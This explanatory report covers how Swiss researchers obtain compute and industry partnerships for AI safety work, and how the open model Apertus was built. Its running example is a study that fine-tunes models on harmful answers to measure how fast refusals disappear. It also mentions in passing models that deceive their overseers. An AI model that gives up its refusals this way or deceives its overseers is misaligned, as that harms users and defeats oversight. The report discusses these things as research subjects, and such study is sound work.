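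The initiative awarded 8.5 million GPU hours in its third call for large projects, in spring 2026, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That equals about 970 GPUs running for a year, or just under a tenth of a machine with 10,000 GPUs, and would be enough for 17 projects with 500,000 hours each. If the initiative keeps to its plan for 2026, it has between 1.5 and 11.5 million hours left for the fourth call and all the year's small projects. At the lower figure, the fourth call could support at most three large projects.

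CSCS also awards time on Alps to physicists, chemists and climate scientists through its own calls. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reported in October 2026 that the next version of the Swiss language model was training on thousands of the machine's processors. It isn't clear whether this training counts against the 10 to 20 million hours.

### Small projects

A small project can get up to 32,000 GPU hours, and the initiative reviews applications every month, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration*. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* gives the length of the grant as six months, so 32,000 hours is enough to run about seven GPUs continuously. This is more than enough for the study of refusals and a first round of training experiments on small models.

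Applicants submit a two-page proposal describing their objectives, method, computing needs and expected impact, according to the *Open Call* from Swissnex, Switzerland's network for promoting its science abroad. Swissnex invites researchers from Europe and beyond to apply. The EPFL AI Center adds that at least one key team member must come from a Swiss academic institution, so a foreign group needs a Swiss partner before applying.

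People who already hold grants review the small proposals. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Swiss AI Members* asks them for no more than one review a month and warns that repeatedly declining may count against their own future proposals. These reviewers know what it takes to run a project on Alps, but they compete with the applicant for the same computing time, and most of them work in other fields. A proposal on model refusals could go to a specialist in radiology or weather models. The applicant should therefore use part of the two pages to explain why the question matters, which a security researcher would already know.

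### Large projects, step by step

Twice a year the initiative invites proposals for large projects, mainly from teams that want more than 500,000 GPU hours. It is unclear whether a team that needs only 100,000 should apply. The initiative said in both of its 2025 calls that smaller requests were possible, and EPFL still writes that requests "can exceed" 500,000 hours, which suggests that this isn't a minimum. A professor with a medium-sized project would do well to ask the grants office before spending weeks on a proposal.

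Applicants first submit a declaration of intent with a provisional title, a short abstract and a list of the likely team. For the fourth call, EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* gave the deadline as 24 August 2026, three weeks after the call opened, but the initiative's own submission site gave 17 August. In spring 2025, applicants could also use the declaration to say they were looking for other lead researchers to join them.

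The full proposal was due on 14 September. The most detailed rules are in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Call for Large Grants* from spring 2025, and may have changed since. The call limited the research plan to five pages. Applicants had to explain what they would release and under which licence, how they would obtain their data, and what ethical problems they expected. An appendix had to justify the number of hours requested and show results from a small-scale test on Alps.

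Outside experts then review the science. Two CSCS reviewers separately check whether the project is ready to run, the program uses the processors efficiently, and the hours and timetable are reasonable. In 2025 a panel organised by SNAI also assessed the proposals. The technical review screens out projects with unusable code, so a safety group can be turned down on engineering grounds even if the scientific reviewers strongly favour its research question.

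Successful teams get computing time for one year, but may get fewer hours than they asked for. The initiative warned in 2025 that the number of hours would depend on the total demand from accepted projects. The student with the two large models should therefore decide in advance what to drop. Training both models halfway would be better than fully training only one, because the student could still compare them.

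In 2025 the initiative also expected teams to use two-thirds of their hours in the first six months. A project with 500,000 hours would have to keep about 76 processors busy until the middle of the year and about 38 after that. Presumably this prevents a late rush to use hours before they expire.

At the end of the year, the team submits a report and must credit CSCS and the initiative for the resources. The initiative may also ask the team to work with the two AI centres to document its model and the origin of its training data. These records would be needed if an authority or a court later asked about copyright or personal data.

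Decision times are hard to predict. In spring 2025 the initiative planned to decide within about five weeks. In the third call, proposals were due on 31 March 2026 and projects were to start in July, according to doener's summary, *Swiss AI Initiative Announces 3rd Large Project Call with 2026 Deadlines*. At the same pace, applicants in the fourth call would hear between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. The lack of results on the initiative's grants page on 23 November is therefore not a sign of delay.

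### What the criteria favour

The initiative has named AI safety as a topic in all four calls. The full list for the fourth was:

- large language models
- multimodality (models that combine text with images, sound or other data)
- AI safety
- education
- science, including biology, chemistry, physics and astronomy
- health
- climate and weather modelling
- robotics
- AI and democratic processes, including the media, the law and public administration

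Proposals on other subjects are also welcome. No topic has a reserved share of the computing time, so a safety project competes with projects that model proteins or the climate.

Each proposal must also meet several of the initiative's broader aims, such as open science, ethical use, collaboration between groups, or progress in "core AI capabilities". The initiative counts alignment and safety among these capabilities, along with efficiency and scale. A safety team can therefore meet this aim without making a model more powerful.

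Reviewers compare the proposals on four criteria. In its 2025 rules, the initiative listed the evidence for each one, and it also considered how well a project fitted the call and the initiative's goals.

| Criterion | Evidence named in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scientific excellence | The outside reviewers' judgement |
| Strength and complementarity of the team | Earlier collaboration, varied expertise, work across institutions or disciplines |
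| Expected impact | The value of the open models, data, evaluations or platforms, plus technology transfer and outreach |
| Feasibility within one year | Preliminary results, experience with large AI projects, progress in collecting data, plans for legal compliance |

Under these rules a team shows its impact mainly through what it releases, which favours safety projects that produce a public benchmark, a data set or a safer open model. A project whose main result is a warning, for example that no known training method protects refusals, would have little to release, even though the warning could be more important than another benchmark.

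Some safety results are also dangerous to release. The refusal study would produce a collection of harmful answers and several models that no longer refuse anything. The professor could publish the measurements and analysis code and keep the rest private. The initiative's rules seem to allow this, since the initiative may ask a team to clarify "how or if" it will open-source the results. The proposal should still explain the decision, because a reviewer could mark it down for withholding the models without giving a reason.

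The one-year limit favours teams that already know what they are going to build. A student training a model on filtered data, for example, can prepare the data beforehand, train for six months and spend the rest of the year testing. The limit is a poor fit for open-ended questions, such as when in training a model begins to deceive its overseers, if it ever does. Each experiment would depend on the result of the one before, and the researcher couldn't say in advance how many hours the last one would take or whether there would be anything to find.

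Asking for preliminary results and experience is reasonable when each grant may be worth CHF 1 million. But it favours groups that have used Alps before, and safety researchers who usually work with small models or commercial chatbots are less likely to have done so. A small project is the obvious way for them to get the results and experience they need.

### How the calls have changed

The initiative used to give large projects money for staff and help from its engineers as well as computing time. In spring 2025 it had about CHF 2 million for staff, with a limit of CHF 1 million per project, and applicants had to provide 50% matching funds. It also offered 48 months of its own engineers' time (four people for a year), which applicants did not have to match. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* announcement of the second call lists the same sums. By the third call, applicants could ask for staff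 and research money only "exceptionally", and for no more than CHF 200,000, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* notice of March 2026.

| Call and deadline | Staff money | Initiative's engineers | Who could lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 31 March 2025 | CHF 2 million in total, up to CHF 1 million per project | 48 months | Permanent or tenure-track staff of the ETH Domain |
| Second, 8 September 2025 | CHF 2 million in total, up to CHF 1 million per project | 48 months | Permanent or tenure-track staff of the ETH Domain |
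| Third, 31 March 2026 | Exceptionally, up to CHF 200,000 | Not mentioned in EPFL's notice | Permanent or tenure-track staff of the ETH Domain |
| Fourth, 14 September 2026 | None on EPFL's page, exceptionally up to CHF 200,000 on the submission site | None on EPFL's page, 48 months on the submission site | Professors and senior researchers at any Swiss public research institution |

The cut from CHF 1 million to CHF 200,000 is certain, but it is unclear whether the fourth call still offered money for staff. EPFL's page listed only computing time, while the submission site, which gave the fourth call's deadline for proposals, still listed both the CHF 200,000 and the engineers. The site was also labelled as belonging to the third call, so somebody may have updated the dates and forgotten the rest. The professor has good reason to ask, because CHF 200,000 would more than cover both doctoral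 students for a year.

A clearer change is that a researcher at the University of Bern or a university of applied sciences can now lead a large project without a partner in the ETH Domain. EPFL's professors will face more competition, but senior researchers on their staff can now also lead if they have a doctorate and at least two years of research experience. A fellow of the AI Center who has just finished a doctorate would probably have to join as a co-applicant instead, which requires only a doctorate.

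Companies and charities can be partners in a large project but can't use the computing hours themselves. The initiative evidently has other arrangements for companies, since GGBA's *Western Switzerland steps up support for AI driven innovation* reported that the initiative had given the start-up Neurosoft Bioelectronics computing time on Alps.

### How applications fail

The initiative does not appear to publish success rates or reasons for rejection, so the likeliest mistakes have to come from its rules.

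One mistake is to apply for a large grant without first testing the program on Alps. A program that runs well on eight processors can waste most of its time on 500, because the processors spend longer exchanging data than calculating. The GH200 chips in Alps also combine an Nvidia graphics processor with an Arm-based main processor, so software written for Intel machines may not run on them without changes. A team that has tested its program only in its own laboratory can't show the CSCS reviewers that the program is ready, and can only guess how many hours it needs. A small grant lasts six months and the large calls are about six months apart, so a laboratory can run its tests during one round and apply in the next.

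A professor risks winning computing time before hiring anyone to use it. If the professor applies to the SNSF and the initiative in the same autumn, the computing time could start in January, while the SNSF might not decide until spring. The students would arrive in the summer or later, by which time the initiative would expect the team to have used most of its hours. It is safer to secure the salaries first, or to include a postdoctoral researcher who already works in the laboratory. New doctoral students would also struggle to run a large training job alone, since someone has to notice when a processor fails at night and restart the run. The initiative's engineers, if still available, may therefore be more useful to a small safety group than the staff money.

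A proposal can also fail by asking for too much. CSCS reviewers look at how applicants justify their hours and are likely to question a request for 500,000 hours from a team whose experiment needs 50,000. If the professor inflates the study of refusals to the size of a large project, the proposal will probably do worse than an honest application for a small one.

### What a laboratory can do instead

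A professor who doesn't get time from the initiative can apply directly to CSCS. For a small project, CSCS gives up to 8,000 node hours on Alps. Each node has four GH200 processors, so this is 32,000 GPU hours, the same as the initiative's limit, but spread over a year. CSCS experts check only whether the project is technically sound, so the applicant doesn't have to argue that safety is important. They accept suitable proposals within two months if the machine has room. A research group can apply only once a year and must not already have computing time at CSCS.

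CSCS's production projects cover the middle range, from 10,000 to 250,000 node hours, or 40,000 to 1 million GPU hours. But CSCS reserves its machine-learning platform for proposals that the Swiss AI Initiative doesn't cover. Since AI safety is one of the initiative's named topics, CSCS could tell a safety researcher to apply there instead. CSCS also doesn't accept proposals that it rejected in an earlier call or that applicants have already submitted to another computing programme, so a researcher can't send the same proposal to the initiative first and to CSCS afterwards.

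Before applying for a production project, applicants need preparatory access to Alps to test their program. According to CSCS's *Deadlines for submission*, the next deadline is 17 May 2027, for projects that start on 1 October. That is a long wait for a student who has already started. An annual call named CHRONOS offers still larger allocations on Alps for challenging problems in any field of science (CSCS, 2026).

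Swiss researchers can also apply for time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. *Call for resources open for Swiss researchers* (Jakobsson, 2026) announced a national call for projects that need large allocations for highly parallel simulations. LUMI uses AMD graphics processors, so a team would probably have to adapt software written for Alps. This makes LUMI more suitable for a group with an experienced engineer than for two new doctoral students.

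The professor could also look for a visiting doctoral student. ResearchersJob's *Swiss AI Initiative Visiting PhD Programme 2026 at EPFL, Switzerland* advertised fellowships of CHF 2,500 a month and said that fellows could apply afterwards for up to 50,000 GPU hours to continue their work. The maximum is more than a small project offers and is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch for a short time.

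Safety researchers planning a very large experiment may do best to join a team that already plans to train a model. If that team is willing to filter its data or save copies of the model at several stages, the researchers can study the result for a small fraction of the cost of training their own. They have to reach the team before training starts and accept that someone else will decide most of the model's design.

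## Working with companies and public bodies

Companies can't use the Swiss AI Initiative's computing hours themselves, but they and public bodies can give a laboratory money, realistic test cases and a place to try out the result. The two main ways for them to work with EPFL are through C4DT and through the EPFL AI Center and SNAI. C4DT deals with security, privacy and trust, and has software engineers who turn laboratory prototypes into working programs. The AI Center and SNAI deal with AI in general, and their largest partners can agree a research budget with the universities. The professor who studies how easily extra training removes a model's refusals would probably try C4DT first, because many of its partners have sent staff there to learn about retraining language models.

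### C4DT's partners

C4DT began in December 2017 with eight partners. Fintech News Switzerland named five of them: the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Lausanne University Hospital, the telecoms company Swisscom, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the online bank Swissquote. C4DT's January 2026 project page, *Sécurisation de Digiinov Hmi en adéquation avec le Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*, lists 15 industry partners and 38 laboratories, while the centre's *About us* page lists 14 partners and 46 laboratories.

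The *About us* page doesn't list the partners, but C4DT has named many of them in its workshop reports. According to C4DT's *News*, eight partners attended a workshop on language models in June 2024, and seven attended one on electronic identity in 2025. These partners and the start-ups C4DT has announced since make up most of the membership, though some may have left.

| Type of partner | Names |
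|---|---|
| Federal offices | armasuisse, the federal IT office (FOITT) |
| Companies under federal control | Swiss Post, Swisscom |
| Humanitarian organisation | ICRC |
| Security and IT companies | ELCA, Kudelski Security, SICPA, Be-Ys |
| Bank | Swissquote |
| Start-ups | Brightside AI, Dtangle, Hafnova |

Four of the ten established partners are federal offices or federally controlled companies. None of the ten develops the world's most advanced AI models. C4DT can therefore help a researcher find out how a bank or government office uses AI, but these partners can't provide inside access to a leading commercial model.

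C4DT's *About us* page doesn't give a membership fee. The only membership term C4DT seems to have announced is two years, for start-ups. Brightside AI, which trains employees by sending them simulated phishing messages, joined through what C4DT called its associate partner programme. Dtangle and Hafnova joined later through a "start-up program", which may be the same scheme under a new name. Hafnova (2025) called its membership a significant milestone and praised EPFL's prestige, so the young security company evidently values its association with the university as well as the research.

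### How a project starts

Each year, C4DT offers its partners a selection of one-day workshops and project suggestions. In presenting one such selection, C4DT explained that the suggestions come from the current research of its affiliated laboratories. A project can therefore begin with work a laboratory is already doing, which a partner then decides to support. The professor could offer the study of refusals in this way. The arrangement keeps laboratories from becoming consultants, but a partner whose problem doesn't interest any professor may have to go elsewhere.

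Some partners bring their own questions. The Cyber-Defence Campus, for example, publishes a list of open topics on its website, so outsiders can see what it wanted before the research began. Lenders (2024), presenting the Campus, described seven ways it works with EPFL and the companies around it. Besides the fellowships, they include research projects, master's theses, hackathons and an annual competition for start-ups. The winner receives CHF 100,000 to build a proof of concept. The subject in 2024 was the security of AI, after smartphones in 2023 and connected devices in 2022.

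The canton of Vaud, where EPFL is located, funds smaller projects through its [seal] programme. The programme brings EPFL together with the University of Lausanne and the engineering school HEIG-VD, and pays up to CHF 100,000 or 90% of a project's cost, according to C4DT. Its first call was about cybercrime, and a later one about the security of multimedia content. At EPFL's rates, CHF 100,000 pays a doctoral student for about 18 months, which is long enough to build and test a tool but too short for a thesis.

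The project page from January 2026 describes work of about this size, although it doesn't name the funder. EPFL and HEIG-VD are helping to secure Digiinov HMI, a program that connects the control screens of industrial machines to a company's other computers. They want it to comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act before enforcement begins in 2027, so that the company can continue to sell it in Europe. The project gives the researchers a realistic case to work on, though perhaps little to publish.

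Public bodies also come to C4DT for advice. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre had to respond to a parliamentary motion about the country's most important digital data. C4DT organised the first of three workshops on the subject, took part in the other two and contributed a summary to the final report.

### D-Voting, from student projects to elections

Researchers usually stop working on a program once it is good enough for a paper. The C4DT Factory, the centre's software engineering team, takes promising prototypes from affiliated laboratories and tries to make them usable by other people. According to C4DT's *Publications*, the engineers first assess the state of a project and identify what it needs to become a finished product. They also build demonstrations of new technology, which they archive after two years in a form that anyone can still run on their own computer.

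D-Voting, an electronic voting system for EPFL's internal elections, is the Factory's best-documented project. It started in the laboratory of Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who designs systems that don't depend on a single trusted operator. His group developed an earlier voting system, which EPFL used in 2018. EPFL described it as the first to guarantee cryptographic anonymity and decentralised verification, meaning no single authority has to certify the count.

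Over the following years, students built much of the new system in semester projects. It encrypts the ballots during voting and shuffles them before decrypting them, so nobody can trace a vote to a person. Several servers share the work and keep a common record on a blockchain. Voters have to trust that most of the servers are honest, but they don't have to trust any particular one.

The Factory took on the code in the second half of 2023. Its engineers worked on the blockchain's speed and the user interface's design, according to C4DT's *D-Voting*. In September 2023, C4DT planned to replace the old system by March 2024. C4DT's *d-voting* lists debugging and new features from the third quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024.

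In summer 2024, just over 1,000 people used D-Voting to elect members of the EPFL school assembly. A bug appeared during voting, but the team fixed it and the election went ahead, according to C4DT's *d-voting*. In just over half a year, the system handled four elections and consultations of 1,000 to 2,000 votes each. EPFL used it again for the school assembly in 2025. The Factory still supervises student projects that aim to spread control over more independent servers and make the interface more accessible.

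EPFL therefore took about six years to go from its first system to a larger election on the new one. It was also an easy customer, since it employed the developers and could tolerate a bug in a school assembly vote. A canton would have demanded far more proof before a political election. EPFL researchers have since tested another prototype, Votegral, which is meant to protect voters from coercion. Coercion was evidently still an unsolved problem when D-Voting went into use.

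A safety tool could follow a similar path. The professor's student might write a program that retrains a model on harmful answers and measures how many harmful requests it still refuses. The program would work on the student's own computer and models, but a bank's engineers would need instructions, error messages and technical support. A doctoral student has little reason to spend months providing these, because they don't count towards a thesis. The Factory's engineers are paid to do this work, although they choose which projects to take on.

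### The workshop on fine-tuning

On 19 June 2024, the Factory ran a hands-on workshop on the risks of fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model further on new texts. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a model on its customer correspondence so that the answers match its products and tone. Eight partners took part: armasuisse, FOITT, ELCA, the ICRC, Kudelski Security, SICPA, Swiss Post and Swissquote.

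Participants worked through realistic examples with open-source software and learned to find and correct common mistakes. C4DT's *Fine-tuning pitfalls*, which credits the laboratory of the machine-learning professor Volkan Cevher, lists five subjects:

- Poor training data: if the examples contain mistakes, the model learns the mistakes too.
- The learning rate: this setting determines how much each training step changes the model. If it is too high, training can damage the model, and if it is too low, the model learns very little.
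- Overfitting: the model memorises its examples and then does badly on anything new.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the model learns the new task but loses abilities it had before.
- Evaluation: an organisation that tests the model on its own training examples, for instance, will get a flattering result.

Catastrophic forgetting is close to the professor's question, though the description doesn't mention safety. If extra training on customer letters can make a model forget how to translate, it might also make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. The bank wouldn't notice unless it tested for this. C4DT's partners therefore have a practical reason to care about a study of refusals, even if none of them has worried about someone building a weapon.

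The workshop taught participants about known problems and produced no new research, and C4DT now lists it as retired. But it was cheap for everyone involved, and a professor looking for a partner could start with the eight organisations that attended.

C4DT returned to evaluation on 19 May 2026 with a workshop on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Thirteen people came from ELCA, Kudelski, SICPA and Swisscom, according to C4DT's *Center for Digital Trust’s hands‑on “LLM Benchmarking” workshop* (2026). Anna Sotnikova of EPFL's natural language processing laboratory lectured in the morning, and the engineers did exercises in the afternoon. In *Hands-on Training on LLM Benchmarks*, C4DT promised to teach them how to choose a benchmark for their purpose and how to check a model after fine-tuning. Companies that learn this could add a test of refusals to their usual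 checks at little extra cost.

### How much of the work concerns AI

C4DT became known for its work on cryptography and privacy, but most of its events are now about AI. Its project showcase, policy papers and conferences give a rough idea of how its work is divided between these subjects.

| Output | Total | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the showcase | 47 | At least 8, going by the laboratory |
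| Policy papers (the Insight series) | 6 | 2 |
| Summaries of conferences and round tables (Observer nos. 13 to 17) | 5 | 4 |
| Autumn conferences, 2024 to 2026 | 3 | 3 |

The first row is the least certain, because C4DT lists the showcase projects by laboratory, and a machine-learning laboratory can also work on privacy. Sixteen projects come from laboratories specialising in cryptography, privacy or decentralised systems, and eight from laboratories for machine learning or data science. Another twelve, from laboratories such as Salathé's digital epidemiology group, may have used AI. Even if all twelve did, AI probably accounts for less than half of the showcase.

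The Factory has helped with at least one AI project relevant to safety, aiFlows, from Robert West's data science laboratory. aiFlows began as a tool for translating computer code and grew into a framework that defines how AI agents work with each other and with people. A safety researcher could use such a framework to study whether a group of agents stays within its permissions.

The policy papers are mostly about data. The first four deal with public services in the age of digital platforms, a national data policy, privacy in data sharing, and the reuse of health data. The fifth recommends how to use AI in the Swiss administration, and the sixth gives policymakers a framework for identifying problems of trust when AI systems reuse health data. The conferences have covered AI's impact on elections, AI agents and AI sovereignty. Their topics reflect the current concerns of partners and officials,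 while the showcase presents what laboratories have built over many years. A researcher with a new question about AI agents may therefore find it easier to get an audience at C4DT than to find engineers there who know the subject.

### The conference on AI sovereignty

On 10 November 2026, C4DT held a public conference about how Switzerland could depend less on American and Chinese AI. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as a country's or organisation's capacity to control its own AI models, data and infrastructure, and the legal and economic conditions around them. The organisers pointed to two shocks from the first half of 2026, when export controls restricted foreigners' access to the most advanced American models and some companies used up a year's AI budget within months.

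The programme started with speakers on Britain, Singapore, Spain and Canada, then turned to Swiss research. Antoine Bosselut was to present Apertus, and Rachid Guerraoui was to explain how organisations could run large open models on their own machines. In the afternoon, companies and lawyers were to discuss what a national strategy would require. The organisers wanted "actionable recommendations", including on who should invest and which institutions should be responsible.

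The recordings are online, according to C4DT's *Featured*, but C4DT doesn't appear to have published written recommendations yet. It may still do so, since it summarised its 2024 and 2025 conferences in its Observer series some time afterwards.

West's talk was the one closest to AI safety. Its title called alignment "a sovereignty problem", and the programme linked it to the challenge of giving models Swiss values from the beginning of training. There is a good argument for this view, because if a foreign company decides what a model will refuse, a Swiss hospital or ministry that uses it has to accept that company's judgement. But a model could deceive its users even if Switzerland owned every part of it, and one rented from abroad could be safe. If the government aimed only for control, it would not learn which of its models are safe to use.

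### Joining through the AI Center and SNAI

The EPFL AI Center and the ETH AI Center in Zurich run a joint programme for companies through SNAI. Their *Industry Partnerships* describes three levels but gives no prices.

Small and medium-sized companies can join the SME Circle, a community that offers online meetings, educational material and help with open models such as Apertus. The AI centres emphasise free resources for this group. The circle is a good starting point for a small company that wants to know whether Apertus suits its customer service.

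SNAI membership is for companies that treat AI as a priority. Members get one contact person for both universities, a presence at events, publicity, and access to students and researchers through challenges and projects. The EPFL AI Center has its own *Industry Partnership Program* with similar benefits. It promises companies access to its AI laboratories and the Swiss Data Science Center, priority at events, and opportunities to recruit students.

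A strategic partnership includes membership and lasts several years. The partner gets a "custom research wallet", a budget that it coordinates with the universities and can use to support efforts such as the Swiss AI Initiative. The partner can also agree a plan for donations to fellowship programmes.

A company is likely to have more influence through the research budget than through donations. Since the AI Center's fellows propose their own topics, a donor to the whole programme has little control over what they study. A jointly coordinated budget lets the company help decide what to fund. That money could go to safety research that nobody else will support, or to work that mainly helps the company's own products. The AI centres' description doesn't cover how the parties decide.

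The companies that have joined want different things. EPFL AI Center's *Our ecosystem* describes the partnerships in a sentence or two each.

| Company | Relationship | Stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Swisscom | Strategic partner of SNAI | Reliable and trustworthy AI for the Swiss economy |
| Google | Industry member of SNAI | Human-AI interaction, evaluation of generative models, languages, climate and weather |
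| Sony | Framework agreement with EPFL | AI for scientific discovery and innovation |
| Julius Baer, a private bank | Industry member of SNAI | None given, but it was the first financial institution to join |
| Audemars Piguet, a watchmaker | Industry member of SNAI and the AI Center's programme | Manufacturing, operations and customer experience |

Swisscom is the only strategic partner named here. In its announcement, Swisscom said it wanted closer relations with researchers in large generative models and supercomputing, and hoped to strengthen Swiss sovereignty in AI. It also mentioned its Swiss AI platform, so its interest in a good Swiss model is commercial as well as public-spirited. It didn't say how much it would pay.

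Google's contribution is the most relevant to safety research. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, has funded AI research in Switzerland. Google's collaboration with the universities builds on that funding and supports work on evaluating generative models. Evaluation can mean testing whether a model writes good German or whether it helps with dangerous requests. The AI Center doesn't name the projects or the amount, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money goes to safety.

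Google also develops generative models and publishes some of them, the Gemma family, in a form that anyone can retrain. The professor's student might well want to include one in the study of refusals. If the student found that Gemma lost its refusals faster than rival models, the result would embarrass a company that supports research at the university. This doesn't mean that Google would interfere or has ever tried to, but readers of an evaluation that a developer paid for should know who chose the models and whether the developer could comment before publication.

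### How partners can influence research

A company can influence research without suppressing any papers, by funding questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it. A bank might fund a study of whether its chatbot quotes the correct fees, but not one of whether its credit model treats women unfairly. Even if every paper from the first study were honest, the public would still learn nothing about how the credit model treats women.

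Partners help C4DT choose the subjects of its programme. C4DT organised its February 2025 round table on AI in software development with ELCA, an IT company that develops software. In September 2025 it held one on quantum technology and security with SICPA, which makes security inks and identification systems. SICPA also works with EPFL on cryptography for electronic identity, and one of its staff was interviewed for a C4DT publication that discussed the national vote on the subject, according to C4DT's *News*. At the conference on sovereignty, an ELCA executive was to give the Swiss industry's perspective.

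None of this is improper. The companies know their subjects well, and C4DT names them openly. But the companies benefit when the audience decides it needs better security or more Swiss suppliers. A programme planned with consumer groups or trade unions might have covered different risks.

A workshop at C4DT also suggests that partnership doesn't prevent criticism. EPFL professors held it to discuss the faults that a public intrusion test had found in the e-voting system of Swiss Post and the company Scytl. They invited two people from Swiss Post, and C4DT announced that the speakers would explain to a non-technical audience what the problems were and why they mattered. This is how a university should treat an organisation it works with. However, this was an easy case because the faults were already public. It would be harder to discuss a fault that only the laboratory and the partner knew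 about.

Security researchers can have a legitimate reason to delay publication. If they find a way to extract patients' records from a hospital's model, the hospital needs time to fix the flaw before attackers read the paper. Researchers often allow about 90 days. A delay with a fixed end date protects patients, but a partner that can extend the delay whenever it likes can suppress the result without forbidding publication.

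C4DT also promises its partners early access to new technology. This does little harm if it means a demonstration shortly before a paper appears, but it would be a problem if the laboratory had to keep a method secret while a partner developed a product.

A laboratory's dependence on a partner matters as well. A professor with an SNSF grant can manage without a company that pays for one postdoctoral researcher, but a professor who pays three salaries with the company's money would have to think about those employees before publishing something the company would dislike, even though the company might never ask for anything. This risk will grow if federal budget cuts push more laboratories towards private money.

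EPFL's published list of supporters, *Donors and Partners*, includes Swisscom, SICPA, Swissquote and Qualcomm, as well as Schmidt Sciences. A professor applying to Schmidt Sciences can therefore mention its existing relationship with EPFL. However, the entry doesn't show whether Schmidt Sciences paid for work on AI, and a donor's name alone isn't enough to judge a particular project.

The AI centres argue that partnerships turn research into benefits for society and the economy. The AI Center adds that they help research reach application faster and promote responsible AI. University offices that deal with companies commonly make such claims, but D-Voting provides some evidence for them. Students developed the system for years and engineers debugged it for months, yet one of its bugs appeared only in a real election. AI agents are also likely to have faults that appear only in real use. Swiss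 Post or a bank could show researchers how agents fail with real customers and old software, conditions that no laboratory can fully imitate.

Partnership therefore makes most sense when the partner wants to know about the fault. If fine-tuning had damaged Swissquote's chatbot, the company would presumably want to find out before its customers did. Public money or an independent foundation is a better source of funding for studies whose likely results would hurt the partner's sales or help its critics.

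### Checking a partnership before it starts

The public descriptions of C4DT, the AI Center's programme and SNAI's partnerships don't explain who may publish or who owns the results. A researcher has to settle this in the contract, and an outsider judging the work should ask to see the relevant clauses. Suppose a bank offers to help with the study of refusals by providing its fine-tuned chatbot and one salary. These questions would be worth asking:

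- Who picked the question? It is a good sign if the laboratory proposed the study before the bank became involved, or if the partner published its topics in advance, as the Cyber-Defence Campus does. The professor should also be able to add other models to the comparison without the bank's consent.
- Who may publish? The researchers should be free to publish unwelcome results. The bank can reasonably check the draft for customer data and trade secrets, but within a fixed period, such as 30 days.
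- How long can the bank delay publication to fix a fault? The contract should set a date after which the researchers can publish even if the bank has done nothing.
- Who owns the result? The contract should deal separately with the data, the models and the testing program. The bank could keep its customer letters and chatbot while EPFL keeps the program and the right to release it. Neither should release a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.
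- What happens if the bank leaves? A partner may commit to only two years of a four-year doctorate. The laboratory should have another source of money for the rest, and the student should keep the right to use the data already collected.
- What will readers learn about the money? The paper should name the bank, describe what it provided and state whether it saw the draft. If the bank objects to this, the professor should find another partner.

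## Releasing a public model: Apertus and the safety work built on it

The researchers behind the open language model Apertus have published almost everything, whereas a laboratory that studies a bank's chatbot has to negotiate what it may publish. They released the finished model, the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, and copies of the model from intermediate stages of training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how they made the model. They put most of their effort into consent, privacy, languages and transparency, and deliberately put less into resisting misuse. These choices indicate what the two universities mean by trustworthy AI.

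The first version of Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one took about 6 million GPU hours, or 30 to 60% of what the Swiss AI Initiative now plans to award in a year. Each size comes as a base model, which only continues a text, and as an "Instruct" model, which the team trained further to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests.

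Most models that people call open are only "open-weight". Anyone can download and run Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, but the companies don't publish the training data. Apertus is "fully open", so an outsider with enough computing time could repeat the whole training process.

### Filtering the training data

The team used only openly available data. Most of it came from the web, where a site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. Training sets combine copies of the web from many years. Developers who respect robots.txt usually apply the rules in force when each page was copied, so a newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2024 would still have its articles from 2015 in the data.

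Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the newer rules to the older copies. They collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language sites that contributed the most text and the million largest sites in other languages. If a site blocked AI programs by then, they deleted its text from all the copies made between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

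The method has gaps. The team kept the text of any site whose robots.txt file it couldn't find, and it didn't apply opt-outs made after January 2025. Because opt-outs applied to websites rather than authors, an article that someone reposted on a more permissive site could also have stayed in the data.

Two other filters dealt with the content. One replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It did not cover names, home addresses or phone numbers, and the team didn't apply it to mathematics and code because it raised too many false alarms there. The other removed the 5% of documents in each of nine languages that a classifier rated as most toxic. The classifier was trained on examples of violence, abuse and prejudice about race, gender, religion or disability, so an article that explained in neutral scientific language how to grow a dangerous virus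 would probably have passed.

When it later trained the model to answer questions, the team also excluded data whose licence didn't allow commercial use and redistribution. In a trial on the smaller model, this lowered results by about 6% on average. The score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell from 53.8% to 39.1%. The team accepted the loss for the sake of responsible development, which a company competing for customers would find harder to do.

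### A loss that skips some tokens

A language model can memorise passages from its training data and later recite them, which may infringe copyright or reveal private information. To prevent this, the team used a variant of the "Goldfish loss". A loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Normally it measures how badly the model predicts each token from those before it. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

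L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that token given the earlier ones. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if training skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The team skipped about one token in 50.

If the skipped token in the sentence "The committee meets every second Tuesday in the old library" is "Tuesday", the model still uses the word to predict the rest of the sentence, but it is not trained to predict "Tuesday" itself. When later prompted to continue the passage, it has to guess the day and may write "Friday". A passage of 500 tokens contains about ten such gaps. If the model had a 50% chance of predicting each one correctly, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

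The program has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, because otherwise the model would learn the skipped tokens when the passage came up again. The program therefore decides whether to skip each token by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before it.

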